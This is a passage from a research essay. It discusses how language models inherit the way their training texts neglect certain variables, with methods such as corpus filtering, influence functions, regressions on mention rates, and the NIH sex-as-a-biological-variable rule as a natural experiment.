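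Models can learn a pattern even when the filter has removed every example of it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), models still handled phrases like "a beautiful five days" because related phrases remained in the corpus. The crop corpora go no lower than 10%, but a version with no mentions would show whether a model could infer from unexplained variation in harvests that something was missing.

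Adding text is easier, since nobody has to find every instance first. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) replaced 1% of a 100-million-token corpus with synthetic text, in which only about 3,000 sentences showed the target pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) comes closer to varying a mention rate. It kept synthetic text at 0.1% of the corpus and changed only how evenly the texts mentioned different countries. The most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest in the least even corpus and 11 times as often in the most even one.

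### Estimating which texts matter

Retraining a model once for every document would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. A common form is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text)

Here g(text) gives how strongly the training penalty on that text responds to each parameter, g(answer) does the same for the answer, and H describes how the average penalty curves as the parameters change. A text scores highly when parameter changes that make it more probable also make the answer more probable. H is too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

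In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the highest-scoring texts matter by retraining models without them. For each of 15 points of grammar, they set aside the sentences that demonstrated it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 points of grammar and all five starting models. The median difference was about 12 points. This is a good design for the crop experiment because removing any large set of reports might do some harm, and a matched random group controls for that.

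Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the texts that contain what a model learns. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the right construction. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact, and many named only one. Keyword search did better than influence scores on one of the four points of grammar. The study used a single seed and small models, but the result suggests using influence scores to find candidates and retraining to confirm them.

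Search tools for open corpora can supply the counts. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in the OLMo models' full training data that match their output word for word. *TokenSmith* (2025) lets researchers search and edit a corpus for experiments, and *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of people, places and things more accurately than a search for their names. Tracing a model's output can't show what the model left out, so researchers testing for neglect have to choose the variable first and then search for it.

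### From small models to large ones

The island has two causes and perfectly accurate reports, whereas a real field has hundreds of causes, some of them unidentified. Models trained on the island's reports also have no other source of information about acidity, while a current model may have learned about a neglected factor from a textbook or another field. A steep slope on the island would therefore show that neglect can transfer, but not that it does in a model people use.

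The researchers could make the island more realistic by adding a short handbook to each corpus explaining that rain and acidity have equal effects, since blood research has a similar specialised literature on time of day. If one handbook flattened the slope, developers might be able to correct neglect by adding a little text. If the models could answer questions about the handbook but still seldom mentioned acidity, adding knowledge would not be enough.

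Small models are a poor guide to large ones, partly because they may never learn the thing under test. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested models trained on a small corpus, and they scored 4.9% on the meaning of "let alone". A model that understood the phrase would score near 100%, so filtering it out could not show how models learn its meaning. Trends can also reverse with size. Mun and colleagues found that a context that should strengthen a link did so 82% of the time in the smallest Pythia model, but only about half the time in the largest models they tested.

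One compromise would be to continue pretraining a larger open model on the island reports. Such a model would already have general knowledge of farming and could write proper explanations. But texts added at the end of training can have an outsized effect, as they did in Tice and colleagues' experiment, so the slope might be steeper than if the texts were spread throughout pretraining.

### Models that nobody outside can retrain

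The companies behind the strongest models don't release their training data, so outsiders can only compare a model's answers with the literature and with the world. They would need a list of factors, how important each one is, and how often the texts and the model mention it. The importance ratings have to come from a ground truth such as experiments or surveys. Chen and colleagues' comparison of disease mentions with survey rates shows how much can depend on choosing the right ground truth.

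Importance also has to enter the calculation. Writers and models may both mention important factors more often, which would produce a correlation even if the model had learned nothing from the writers' habits. An invented example with three factors shows how to separate the two:

| Factor | Importance | Mention rate in texts | Model that copies texts | Model that follows importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
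| Dose | high | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cage size | low | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Time of day | high | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Dose and cage size cannot distinguish the two models, but time of day can, because it is important and neglected. With many factors, researchers could fit the equation

model's mention rate = a + b × (texts' mention rate) + d × importance

in which b plays the part of the transfer slope. It would be weaker evidence than a slope from retraining, since something else, such as how easy a factor is to explain, could raise both mention rates.

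Outsiders would have to estimate the texts' rates from papers or open corpora. This is feasible even for rare material. *Data Caricatures* (2025), for example, reports a search through 12 open corpora for African American Language. The list can include only factors whose importance somebody has measured, which is a harder limit. For example, it would once have left out the humidity that affects perovskite crystals.

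### When the reporting rules change

Sometimes an outside body changes how often a field mentions a variable, which comes closer to an experiment. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, began to require researchers to consider sex as a biological variable. If papers then mentioned sex more often, models trained on later papers should too, even though the biology of sex had not changed.

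The rule affected the texts unevenly. *Recommendations for a Better Understanding of Sex and Gender in the Neuroscience* reports that the number of neuroscience papers including both sexes rose by 50% after funders adopted such policies, but only 5% of studies compared them. *The male default prevails in biomedical research* gives a similar figure for neuroscience and psychiatry in 2019. *Neuroimaging Investigations of Obesity* reports that the share of brain-imaging studies of obesity that treated sex as an important variable went from 12.8% to 13.2%. *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan* found that only 6 of 17 mouse studies published since 2020 used both sexes and compared them, about the same share as in its whole sample. Little change in a model would not show whether neglect transfers if the texts themselves hardly changed.

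A narrower rule had a clearer effect. In April 2019 the journal *Diabetes* began to require studies of human islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin, to report details of the donor, including sex. *Consideration of sex as a biological variable in diabetes research* scored islet papers on their consideration of sex. The average score rose from 1.66 in 2018 to 2.5 in 2020. The change was sharp and has a known date, but it covers only a few dozen papers a year in one journal.

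Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so researchers would also need a comparison field whose reporting stayed the same. They would also have to account for old papers, which remain in the corpus. Suppose a rule raises a field's mention rate from 20% to 50%, and the field publishes the same number of papers each year. After ten years under the old habits and two under the new rule, the rate for the whole record is (10 × 20 + 2 × 50)/12, or 25%, a rise of 5 points. If a newer model's mention rate is 6 points higher than an older one's for this field, and 2 points higher for the comparison field, the slope is (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8.

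The signal is weak. With 1,000 answers behind each of the four mention rates, the margin of error on that 4-point difference would be about 6 points, and with 10,000 it would still be nearly 2. A better version, also only a proposal, would continue pretraining two copies of one open model, one on papers from before the rule and the other on the same number from after it, so that the old papers no longer dilute the new ones. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a small synthetic version of this comparison, with eight models for each of five seeds, each model trained on a different invented "era". The total counts stayed fixed across eras, and only the support for each answer changed.

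Researchers using this natural experiment would need to check whether the model's claims about sex are true, as well as count them. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 recent studies whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex or gender. Fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence consistent with the claim. A model trained on such papers might mention sex more often and be wrong more often when it did.
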